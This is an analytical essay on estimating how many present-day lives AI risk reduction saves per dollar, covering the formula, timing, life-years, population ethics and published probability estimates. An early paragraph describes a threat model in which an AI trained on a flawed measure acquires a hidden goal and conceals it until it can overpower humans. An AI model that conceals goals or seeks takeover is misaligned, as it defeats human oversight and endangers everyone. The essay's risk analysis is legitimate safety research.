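# Expected lives saved by reducing AI risk, counting only people alive today

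## What the calculation multiplies and how to read its answer

People who work to prevent catastrophes from artificial intelligence often defend the work by pointing to future generations, who would never live if humanity died out. Another defense counts only people alive at the time of the calculation. The calculation estimates how many of them a given sum of money, or a given researcher, would save in expectation, and the cost per life saved. Published estimates of that cost range from a few dollars to tens of thousands of dollars.

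The catastrophe usually considered is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and, in the worst versions, everyone dies. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe one way this could happen. Developers train a system to score well on a measure of success that poorly captures what they intend. The system ends up with a different goal, which it conceals until AI systems are collectively powerful enough to defeat any human response.

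The argument from present lives developed mainly in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Lewis made a rough first estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), and knew of no earlier attempt to put numbers on the argument. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued in *Post 45* (2022) that a 1% chance of AI causing extinction within his lifetime was reason enough to act, with no moral philosophy needed. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), told readers under about 50 that AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

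A 1% chance of extinction does not yet give a price, though. It is one number out of four.

### The formula

expected lives saved = people counted × probability of catastrophe × death share × relative risk reduction

cost per life saved = money spent ÷ expected lives saved

The people counted are usually everyone alive, about 8 billion. The probability of catastrophe is the chance that it happens within a stated period if nobody funds the action under discussion. The death share is the fraction of living people whom the catastrophe would kill. It is 1 if everyone dies and less if there are survivors. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so their death share is at least 5/9. The relative risk reduction is the fraction of the catastrophe's probability that the action removes.

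Suppose, as an invented example, that 8 billion people face a 5% probability of a catastrophe that would kill them all, and that a $1 billion program removes 0.1% of the risk. Without the program, expected deaths are 400 million. The program prevents a thousandth of those deaths, saving 400,000 expected lives at $2,500 each. That is a little under the $3,000 to $5,500 per life that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for its top charities.

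Because the formula is a simple product, doubling any factor doubles the lives saved and halves the cost per life saved, and an error in any factor changes the answer by the same proportion. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), written by a university freshman choosing a career, runs a similar multiplication for a single researcher but also counts some future people. It used a default probability of catastrophe of 0.75%, which it credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. In a simple product, that correction alone multiplies the lives saved by 33.

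### Relative and absolute reduction

"Removes 0.1% of the risk" is easy to misread. In the example it means a thousandth of the 5%, so the probability falls from 5% to 4.995%. A reader who takes it to mean 0.1 percentage points would think the probability falls from 5% to 4.9%. They would then calculate that the program saves a thousandth of 8 billion people, or 8 million expected lives at $125 each, which understates the cost per life by a factor of 20.

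The size of that factor depends on how likely the catastrophe is. For the same 8 billion people and the same $1 billion:

| Probability of catastrophe | 0.1% as a share of the risk (relative) | 0.1% as percentage points (absolute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40,000 lives, $25,000 each | 8 million lives, $125 each |
| 5% | 400,000 lives, $2,500 each | 8 million lives, $125 each |
| 50% | 4 million lives, $250 each | 8 million lives, $125 each |

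The right-hand column stays the same because an absolute reduction already includes the probability: it equals the probability times the relative reduction. An author who starts from an absolute figure can therefore work out a price without stating how likely the catastrophe is, as Alexander does when he equates a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse with 7,000 lives. The probability still affects whether the figure is believable. Cutting a 5% risk by 0.1 percentage points removes a fiftieth of the danger, but the same cut to a 0.5% risk removes a fifth of it, which is a much bolder claim for the same $1 billion.

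Lewis specifies that his hypothetical project cuts extinction risk "proportionately" by 1%, from 1% to 0.99%. A cut of one percentage point would have eliminated the risk. In many other estimates, it is unclear whether the percentage is a relative reduction or a number of percentage points.

### Expected lives as an average

Governments routinely estimate expected lives saved, including for car safety rules. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), the US road safety agency NHTSA required new cars to warn the driver about unfastened rear seat belts. About 822 unbelted rear passengers die in an average year. The agency expected the warnings to raise belt use among rear passengers aged 11 and over by 3 to 5 percentage points. A belt cuts a rear passenger's risk of death by 55% in a car and 74% in a light truck or van, relative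 to riding unbelted. From inputs like these, NHTSA estimated that the warnings would prevent 26 to 39 deaths a year, at a cost of at least $166.4 million. After counting prevented injuries as fractions of a death and discounting later benefits, it estimated a cost of $3.69 million to $6.85 million per life.

Nobody will ever be able to identify those 26 people. The figure is also still a forecast, because an interim rule in the Federal Register (2026) has delayed the compliance date to September 2028. But crashes are numerous and mostly independent of one another, so if the agency's inputs are right, a reduction close to the average will appear in the death statistics every year.

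The expected number of lives saved is an average over possible outcomes, and it matches none of them, because an AI catastrophe that kills everyone either happens or doesn't. Suppose the hypothetical $1 billion program runs in 20,000 copies of the world that differ in whatever people today are unsure about. In 19,000 copies, no catastrophe was coming, so the program changes nothing. In 999 of the other 1,000, catastrophe happens despite the program. In the remaining copy, the program prevents it and saves 8 billion people. Averaged over all 20,000 copies, that is 400,000 lives saved per copy.

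Shulman and Thornley apply the same picture to a real set of proposals for reducing the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They expect the proposals to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and think the proposals would plausibly prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000 worlds. Multiplying that chance by their death share of 5/9 and by 330 million Americans gives at least 181,500 American lives saved in expectation. This estimate is consistent with the proposals preventing no global catastrophe in 999 of every 1,000 worlds.

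Nanda thinks it is sensible to pay for something that will probably make no difference, and points out that people already insist on bridges and planes with failure rates far below 0.1%. He grants that a reasonable person could disagree. In his favor, the odds look ordinary for any single person. The invented program lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 20,000, and wearing a seat belt also makes no difference on nearly every trip. But in the AI case all 8 billion people share one outcome, so the program either helps all of them or none. Someone who dislikes staking money on one long shot therefore has a reason to value the program below its average result, and the formula doesn't account for this aversion to risk.

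The average must also include the cases where the money does harm. Commenters on the freshman's post objected that safety research may have made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The author said this could be modeled as a 90% chance that doubling the number of safety researchers cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which averages to a cut of 8%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the average would be zero, regardless of the size of the field.

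### Marginal and average effect

Even if every factor is correct, the answer may not apply to the decision at hand. The $2,500 in the example is an average cost, the whole $1 billion divided by everything it achieved. A donor with another $1,000 to give needs the marginal effect, which is what the next dollar achieves after all the others have been spent.

The average and marginal contributions usually differ because people tend to do the most promising work first. In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022), Jordan Taylor estimated one researcher's contribution by assuming that the whole field has a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work might matter, then dividing that chance by the number of people expected in the field. A commenter replied that this gives an average, and that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have.

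To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 1,000 researchers together remove 10% of the risk, and that 500 would have removed 8%. The 1,000 remove an average of 0.01% each, but the last 500 add only 2% together, or 0.004% each. Saving a life by adding people at that stage therefore costs two and a half times what the average implies. Another commenter called the objection nitpicky, which would be fair if returns fell only slightly, but nobody has measured how fast they fall. In a very young field, returns could even rise for a while if early work makes later work more productive.

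### Counting only people who exist

Some authors count only the living because it makes the argument simpler. Others do so out of a moral conviction that philosophers call the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people who exist or will exist anyway. Versions of the view differ on exactly which people this includes. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* begins with the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The main rival is the total view, which the textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. On the total view, a new happy life counts as much as the same happiness added to an existing life.

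The person-affecting view is attractive because no existing person is worse off if a couple decides against having a child. Under this view, the harm of extinction includes the deaths of the people alive at the time but not the loss of all future generations.

How much that excludes depends on the numbers. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives an example in which you can donate $4,500 to one of two organizations. A malaria charity would use it to save a child, who would live another 70 years. An organization that works on nuclear risk would use it to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means a hundred quadrillion future lives, the second gift is worth ten lives in expectation, or 700 years. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it is worth less than a millionth of one life. Thornley chose these figures to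 isolate the moral question, not to estimate what such a gift achieves. At the invented AI program's $2,500 per life, the same $4,500 would save 1.8 present lives in expectation, without counting any future people. Whether the argument works for someone with a person-affecting view therefore depends largely on how much risk each dollar removes.

The view has well-known problems. If someone can create either Amy, whose life would be barely worth living, or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful, many versions permit either choice, because Amy is not worse off for existing and Bobby, if never created, does not exist to lose anything. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Thornley thinks every version of the view fails because of this and related problems. But the calculation does not depend on the view being true. He notes wide agreement that the interests of existing people give some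 reason to reduce the risk of extinction, whatever one thinks about the unborn. Someone who also expects a good future can treat the present-lives figure as a minimum and add to it.

People who count only present lives may disagree about what to fund with people who also count future lives. Alexander thought that in practice they rarely would. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that any such agreement was very fragile and could easily end as more money flowed into the field or as the evidence changed. The formula gives a reason to take that seriously. If each further dollar removes less risk, the cost of saving a present life rises, and a donor who counts only present lives will find a better use for the money sooner than one who also counts future lives.

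## Which people are counted, and how many will still be alive

The world population is now 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations projections reproduced in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). Lewis used 7.6 billion in 2018, and most later estimates use 8 billion. Replacing 8 billion with the current figure raises the estimate of lives saved by only a few percent. Timing can matter far more, because an AI catastrophe may be decades away, and many people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

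### How many of today's people will be left

About 63.6 million people will die in 2026. The UN expects yearly deaths to reach 91.9 million in 2050 as the world's population ages, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026). The total population keeps growing because births currently outnumber deaths by two to one. But if we count only people alive today, the number still living falls every year.

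About a third of the people projected to be alive in 2050 will have been born after 2025. The UN projects a population of 9.66 billion for 2050 (Visic, *Population Projections by Country to 2100*), and *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu 2024) puts the number under 25 at 3.25 billion. The remaining 6.4 billion were already alive in 2025 and make up 78% of that year's population.

A life table, which lists the chance of surviving to each age, gives the share for other dates. In the UN's 2026 table, which GeoRank reproduces, 921 of every 1,000 newborns reach age 40 and 781 reach 65. A 40-year-old therefore has an 85% chance of living another 25 years. Doing the same for every age group and adding up the survivors gives:

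| Years from 2026 | Share of today's people still alive | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 8.0 billion |
| 10 | 92% | 7.7 billion |
| 25 | 76% | 6.3 billion |
| 50 | 43% | 3.6 billion |

These shares are based on death rates at each age staying at their 2026 level, which is probably too pessimistic. The United Nations expects life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. If death rates fall as projected, nearly half of today's people would still be alive after 50 years.

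### Spreading the risk over time

Nobody knows the year of a possible catastrophe, so the calculation has to weigh each year by its probability. For a catastrophe that kills everyone:

expected deaths of present people = sum over all years of (chance that the catastrophe happens in that year × present people still alive in that year)

The yearly chances are the ones that someone would assign today, and together they add up to the total probability of catastrophe.

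The invented $1 billion program described earlier removes 0.1% of a 5% risk. With 8.3 billion people and no adjustment for timing, that risk amounts to 415 million expected deaths, so the program saves an expected 415,000 lives at about $2,400 each.

Suppose the 5% risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, at 0.5% a year. The first year adds about 41 million expected deaths, and the tenth adds about 38 million because fewer of today's people are still alive. The total is about 400 million, so the program saves 400,000 lives at $2,500 each. Adjusting for people who die of other causes in the meantime hardly changes the result.

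If the same 5% risk is spread evenly over a century, each year has a 0.05% chance. The first year adds about 4.1 million expected deaths, the 25th about 3.2 million and the 50th about 1.8 million. The last years add almost nothing, since hardly anyone alive today will live to see them. The total is about 186 million, roughly 45% of the unadjusted figure, because the average person alive today has about 45 years left to live. Under this assumption, the program saves 186,000 people alive today at about $5,400 each, more than twice the unadjusted cost.

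An estimate can reasonably count everyone alive today if the danger is expected within a decade, but not if it uses a probability for "this century", because many of those people would die of other causes first. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* combines 8 billion people with a 10% risk from AI, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the century. Lifland assumes that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1% of that risk, and arrives at $375 per life. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the cost per life saved among people alive today would be about $800. If most of the danger fell in the next two decades, the cost would be much closer to $375.

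The program's timing also matters. The examples assume that it removes the same fraction of the risk every year. If its research takes 20 years to have any effect, it cannot reduce the risk during those years, when most of today's people are still alive. Lewis avoided these complications by modeling a single year, but noted that for someone who counts only existing people, the same investment made ten years later would be worth less.

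### Lives and life-years

Counting lives treats the death of an 80-year-old and the death of a toddler as equal losses. Many health economists prefer to count life-years, which requires one more multiplication:

life-years lost = deaths × average years that the victims would otherwise have lived

Lewis took a world life expectancy of 70.5 years, subtracted an average age of 38 and got 32.5 years per person, or 247 billion life-years in total. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) made a similar subtraction with newer figures and rounded the result to 40 years.

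Both numbers are too low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. This method gives a 70-year-old less than four more years, while the life table that GeoRank reproduces gives 14.5. Averaging the remaining life expectancy at each age over the world's actual age groups gives about 45 years per person, or roughly 370 billion life-years for 8.3 billion people.

The later a catastrophe happens, the fewer present lives are at stake, and the number of life-years at stake falls even faster. If it happened 25 years from now, 6.3 billion of the people alive today would still be alive, with about 30 years left each, so about 187 billion life-years would be lost. Compared with a catastrophe today, that is a quarter fewer lives and half as many life-years.

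The victims' ages also affect comparisons with charities that mostly save small children. One commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that an earlier calculation had counted only lives, which probably biased it against the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. At world average death rates, a two-year-old can expect another 74 years, against 45 for the average victim of a catastrophe that killed everyone today. The invented program costs $2,500 per life, less than the $3,000 to $5,500 for GiveWell's charities. But it costs about $56 per life-year, and GiveWell's charities would cost $41 to $74 if they saved only two-year-olds with 74 years ahead of them, so the program would lose its advantage. The charities' true cost per life-year is probably somewhat higher, since many of the children live in places where lives are shorter, such as Africa, where life expectancy at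 birth is about 65.

The conversion also assumes that people keep dying at today's rates. Bostrom estimates that if advanced AI kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Preventing a death in a catastrophe would then save about thirty times as many life-years. The same would be true of saving a child from malaria this year, if the child lived long enough to benefit, so the comparison between the two would change much less than the totals.

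### People who don't exist yet

All the survival adjustments follow from the decision to count only people alive now. Some people who hold person-affecting views find that too narrow. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a 1,000-year timer. Nobody alive today will be there when it goes off, so on the narrowest view, planting it harms nobody. One can avoid this conclusion by also counting people who will exist whatever we decide. On this broader view, if humanity died out in 100 years, we would count the deaths of everyone alive then, but not the loss of the descendants they would have had.

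Including people born after today raises the number counted in a 2050 catastrophe from about 6.4 billion to 9.66 billion. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.29 billion in 2084, so the average over the century is close to 10 billion. If the hypothetical 5% risk is spread evenly over that century, expected deaths are nearly 500 million, and the program's cost per life saved falls from $5,400 to about $2,000. If the risk is confined to the next ten years, including people born after today adds only about 8% to the number of lives.

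It is hard to say who "will exist anyway", though. A commenter on Lewis's post objected that small changes eventually alter the identity of everyone not yet conceived. A billion-dollar program changes who works where, who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2126 would be different individuals from those alive without the program. The view can still work if it counts how many people will exist, whoever they turn out to be. That seems sensible for a calculation like this one, but it gives up some of the original idea that an outcome has to be bad for particular people.

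If only people alive today count, a child born next year is left out of a calculation made now but counts fully in one made after the birth. A donor who follows this rule can therefore predict that they will later regret ignoring that child. Another participant in the same discussion worried that the approach could be self-defeating, because people at every date might do better if they all looked after those who come later than if each group cared only about its contemporaries.

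### The next few generations

A broader count includes future people but stops after a few generations. Laura Duffy modeled this in a 2023 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, wanting a case for reducing existential risk that didn't depend on space colonization or on people living millions of years from now. The report gives equal weight to everyone living in the next 120 to 180 years and none to anyone after that. Duffy, then in their early twenties, based the range on how long their own grandchildren and great-great-grandchildren might live. The report's approach isn't a person-affecting view, because it counts children who would be born only if the catastrophe were avoided.

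Duffy considered existential risk in general, not just AI, and set up 12 scenarios for a $100 million project. The project has either a 20% or a 90% chance of having any effect. If it has one, the chance that the effect is good is either 55% or 90%; otherwise the project backfires and raises the risk. The scenarios also vary the size of the backfire and the amount of risk that a successful project removes. Duffy measures that amount as an absolute reduction in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, per $1 billion. The results are in life-years adjusted for health:

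| Scenarios, with Duffy's rating | Expected reduction per $1 billion, in basis points | Healthy life-years per $1,000 | Compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, extremely plausible | 0.15–0.3 | 13–47 | 0.7–2.5 times |
| 3–5, plausible | 0.8–1.6 | 88–200 | 5–10 times |
| 6–9, possible | 3.2–7.2 | 374–844 | 20–44 times |
| 10–12, implausible | 55–567 | 6,320–67,125 | 330–3,500 times |

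Nets from the Against Malaria Foundation provide an estimated 19 healthy life-years per $1,000. Because the inputs are so rough, Duffy treats two options as comparable unless one is at least ten times better. By that standard, existential risk work is clearly better than the nets only if it reduces risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. Campaigns to free hens from cages did better than the nets. Under Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, existential risk work was more than ten times as cost-effective as these campaigns only in the most implausible scenario.

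A donor who dislikes wasting money or doing harm would rate many of the projects lower. In seven of the 12 scenarios, 45% of the projects that have any effect raise the risk. All seven became worse than doing nothing when Duffy added even a slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm. Projects with a 90% chance of a good effect mostly remained better than doing nothing. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction, would rate existential risk work higher relative to the alternatives. Duffy's assumption that every project does more good than harm on average also favors the projects.

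Duffy's model counts extra generations as well as people alive today. In most scenarios, dividing the life-years saved by the risk removed gives about 1.2 trillion life-years at stake. That is the total for a population of 8 billion over 150 years, so the model seems to treat the catastrophe as coming near the start of the period. Duffy acknowledges that the timing of the risk matters and that the model leaves it out. If the catastrophe came halfway through, about half of those life-years would already have been lived.

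People alive today have about 370 billion life-years left, roughly a third of Duffy's total. The hypothetical program, which reduces the risk of catastrophe by half a basis point for $1 billion, would save about 59 life-years per $1,000 on Duffy's count, three times as many as the nets. If we count only people alive today and assume that the catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately, the program would save about 19 life-years per $1,000, the same as the nets.

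## The probability of catastrophe that goes in

The hypothetical $1 billion program costs about $2,400 per life at a 5% risk, but the 5% is invented. If the program cuts the risk by a fixed proportion, the cost per life is inversely proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so it would be about $1,200 at a 10% risk and about $12,000 at a 1% risk. An author can leave the probability out only by starting from an absolute reduction in risk.

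Authors usually take this probability from someone else. Lifland used Ord's 10%, and the freshman's calculator used 0.75%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), uses 1%, although it cites a survey of AI researchers with medians of 5% and 10%. Raising the probability from 0.75% to 10% cuts the estimated cost of saving a life by a factor of 13. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about the danger, but the figures are also probabilities of different things. They may be for extinction or for loss of control, and may cover a decade or have no end date. Some are also conditional on someone building very advanced AI.

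### Estimates from before 2025

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 10. That includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. Later authors often cite it as a forecast of extinction, as *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) does in a table of risk estimates. Lifland's figure of $375 per life also depends on treating the whole 10% as the chance that everyone dies, which is a stronger claim than Ord made.

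The most cited survey is from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports answers to three versions of the question:

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
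| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end badly, so the probability in the second row should not be higher than in the first. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording alone doubled the median, which would halve an estimated cost per life saved. Adding the 100-year limit did not change the median. Perhaps the researchers expect nearly all of the danger within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date. Although the paper discusses these answers under the heading of human extinction, every version also counts disempowerment that people survive.

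An author also has to choose between the median and the mean answer. The mean is better suited to estimating expected deaths. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the risk is the average of their probabilities, and the median doesn't reflect how high the answers above it are. Using the mean for the 100-year question lowers the program's cost from $2,400 to about $840 per life. However, a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and giving them the same credence as everyone else's is itself a judgment. The survey's organizers ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

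Forecasting tournaments have produced lower numbers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, who have strong records on real-world questions, and 80 experts on the relevant subjects. After they debated one another, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. The medians were four or five times as high, at 2% and 12%, for AI killing at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and it isn't clear how much of their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

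A smaller group of forecasters was far more worried. In Samotsvety (2022), 11 members gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group has ties to effective altruism, so it also published a separate figure, 14%, for the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining the group. The group's post gives little weight to surveys of AI researchers, on the grounds that most researchers don't consider this kind of forecasting their job.

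*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries to base the probability on frequencies instead of opinions. It treats superhuman AI as a member of several larger classes of events and reports how often those events ended in disaster. One class is the arrival of a much more capable species, such as humans. The weighted average share of other species that died out as a result was 6.7%. Another class is dangers that people have already proposed as threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, for which the average chance of extinction was 0.005%.

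A third class is past inventions that looked threatening. None has wiped out humanity, but a frequency of zero would be a poor forecast, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction. With no extinctions after n inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). A list of 12 inventions gives 3.8%, and a list of 80 gives 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends on how many past inventions count as threatening, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that it also depends heavily on the correction.

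Combining the classes in different ways gives an average probability of extinction by 2070 of 0.03% to 4%. For the invented program, that means a cost of $400,000 to $3,000 per life saved. The range is too wide to settle whether the program beats a malaria charity, but it is evidence against treating the danger as pure speculation, and Freitas-Groff uses it that way. The estimates for control are much higher, with AI ending up, on average, with 16% to 26% of the resources now available to humans. Using those percentages as a probability of death would be a mistake, because AI could control a quarter of the world's resources without killing anyone.

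### Surveys and statements from 2025 and 2026

The most usable recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026. It counts an AI-related event as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
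| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even the 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 for nearly the same event. The two panels had different members, so the difference is weak evidence about whether opinion has shifted, but it shows that newer figures aren't always higher.

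Some prominent researchers have become much more alarmed. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI's goals in line with human intentions. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, then called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

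Hubinger's statement suits a present-lives calculation well because he names extinction, which makes the death share 1, and the horizon is short enough that nearly everyone alive today would still be around. At exactly 10%, the program would save a life for about $1,250. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a higher figure of 25%, but for things going "really, really badly". Converting that into a number of deaths requires guessing what he meant.

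Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, has estimated the probability of an AI takeover. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). A week earlier he had told an audience in Toronto that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He described a takeover as AI systems being in charge and impossible to stop, and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). His percentages therefore have to be multiplied by the share of people expected to die in a takeover before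 they can go into the formula.

Christiano's lower figures allow for some slowing of AI development, so the right baseline depends on what is being funded. The baseline for a campaign to slow development should exclude the campaign's own success, which puts it closer to 50%. For a grant to a technical researcher, the donor should include whatever slowing they expect from others.

Lists of these probabilities can mislead because they may mix estimates of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others mean disempowerment. But it introduces the list as estimates of extinction and gives Christiano's as 46%. His earlier guesses, quoted in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, were 22%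 for a takeover and 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Using 46% instead of 20% as the probability of most humans dying would more than double the estimate of lives saved.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the 2023 survey's first question from people attending an event at Harvard. Their average before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about existential risk are also likely to be worried already. Safety researchers such as Hubinger chose their field partly because of such worries, though they have also spent far longer thinking about the question than most people in the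 2023 survey.

### From a century to a year

Ord, Hubinger and Christiano have all given figures of around 10%. Ord's covers a century, Hubinger's a decade and Christiano's a single year. To compare them, suppose that the risk is the same in every year that humanity reaches. Humanity gets through the whole period only if it gets through each year, so:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 ÷ number of years)

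Ord's 10% risk over a century converts to 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or 0.105%, a year. Plain division gives 0.1%, which is close enough, but division works badly for high risks over short periods. Dividing Christiano's 50% risk over three years by three gives about 17% a year, which compounds to only 42% over the three years. The correct annual figure is 21%.

| Estimate | Event | Stated risk | Constant yearly risk |
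|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, median | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.05% |
| Jones | Extinction | 1% in 10 years | 0.10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 10% in 100 years | 0.11% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned takeover | 25% by 2100 | 0.37% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1% |
| Christiano | Takeover | About 10% in 1 year | About 10% |
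| Christiano, full speed | Takeover | About 50% in 3 years | 21% |

Jones's 1% and Ord's 10% imply almost the same yearly risk, because Jones's figure covers a much shorter period. Jones calls his range of 0% to 2% relatively conservative, but it is less so when compared with the survey's 100-year question. The median answer there was 5%, which at a constant rate is about 0.5% per decade, half of what Jones assumes. He describes the 1% as a risk over the next two decades in one part of the paper and over the next decade or so in another.

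Using a century's risk as one year's risk can make a program look far more cost-effective than it is. Suppose the $1 billion program protects people for only one year and removes 0.1% of that year's risk. Ord's 10% over a century converts to 0.105% a year, so the program saves about 8,700 expected lives at $114,000 each. Entering the full 10% as that year's risk lowers the apparent cost to $1,200 per life.

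Assuming a constant yearly risk is convenient, but forecasters tend to expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates allow a better estimate. In the rapid scenario, 1 percentage point of the risk falls before the end of 2030, 4 points in the following 20 years and 5 points in the 50 years after that. If we weight the risk in each period by the share of today's people who would still be alive, the 10% is equivalent to an immediate risk of just under 7%. If the 10% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would be equivalent to about 6%.

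### When the estimate assumes advanced AI

The rapid scenario's 10% applies only if AI progress is in fact rapid. Many other estimates come with a similar condition. In the 2023 survey, for instance, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that the question assumed AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. The cost formula needs an unconditional probability:

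unconditional risk = (chance that advanced AI arrives × risk if it arrives) + (chance that it doesn't × risk if it doesn't)

For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100. It defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labor would. If the 38% also holds for AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, and the risk without AGI is negligible, the unconditional chance of catastrophe is 0.73 × 38%, or about 28%. That is close to the 25% the group gave when asked directly about AI takeover, a slightly narrower event. Using 38% instead of 28% would understate the invented program's cost per life saved, giving $320 rather than about $430.

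The correction is larger for a shorter horizon. Samotsvety put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%. Multiplying 38% by 0.32 gives about 12%, and using that figure instead of 38% more than triples the cost. But these forecasts date from 2022, and the correction is small for people who expect advanced AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040.

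The second half of the formula can matter. The experts in the 2026 panel estimated a 2% risk by 2100 if progress is slow. Someone who considers the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely, and ignores everything in between, would enter (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 2%) = 6%.

One can also convert in the other direction to check whether someone's numbers are consistent. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he puts the risk of takeover within the year on that path significantly above 10%. If AI must reach superintelligence before it can take over, his figures imply that takeover would follow within the year in well over 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrives. A reader who finds that too high would also have to doubt his takeover figure or think superintelligence more likely than he does.

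An unconditional estimate doesn't need to be multiplied by the probability of AGI. Ord's 10%, for example, already allows for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI this century. Doing so would count that chance twice and overstate the cost of saving a life.

### The forecast that Samotsvety never made

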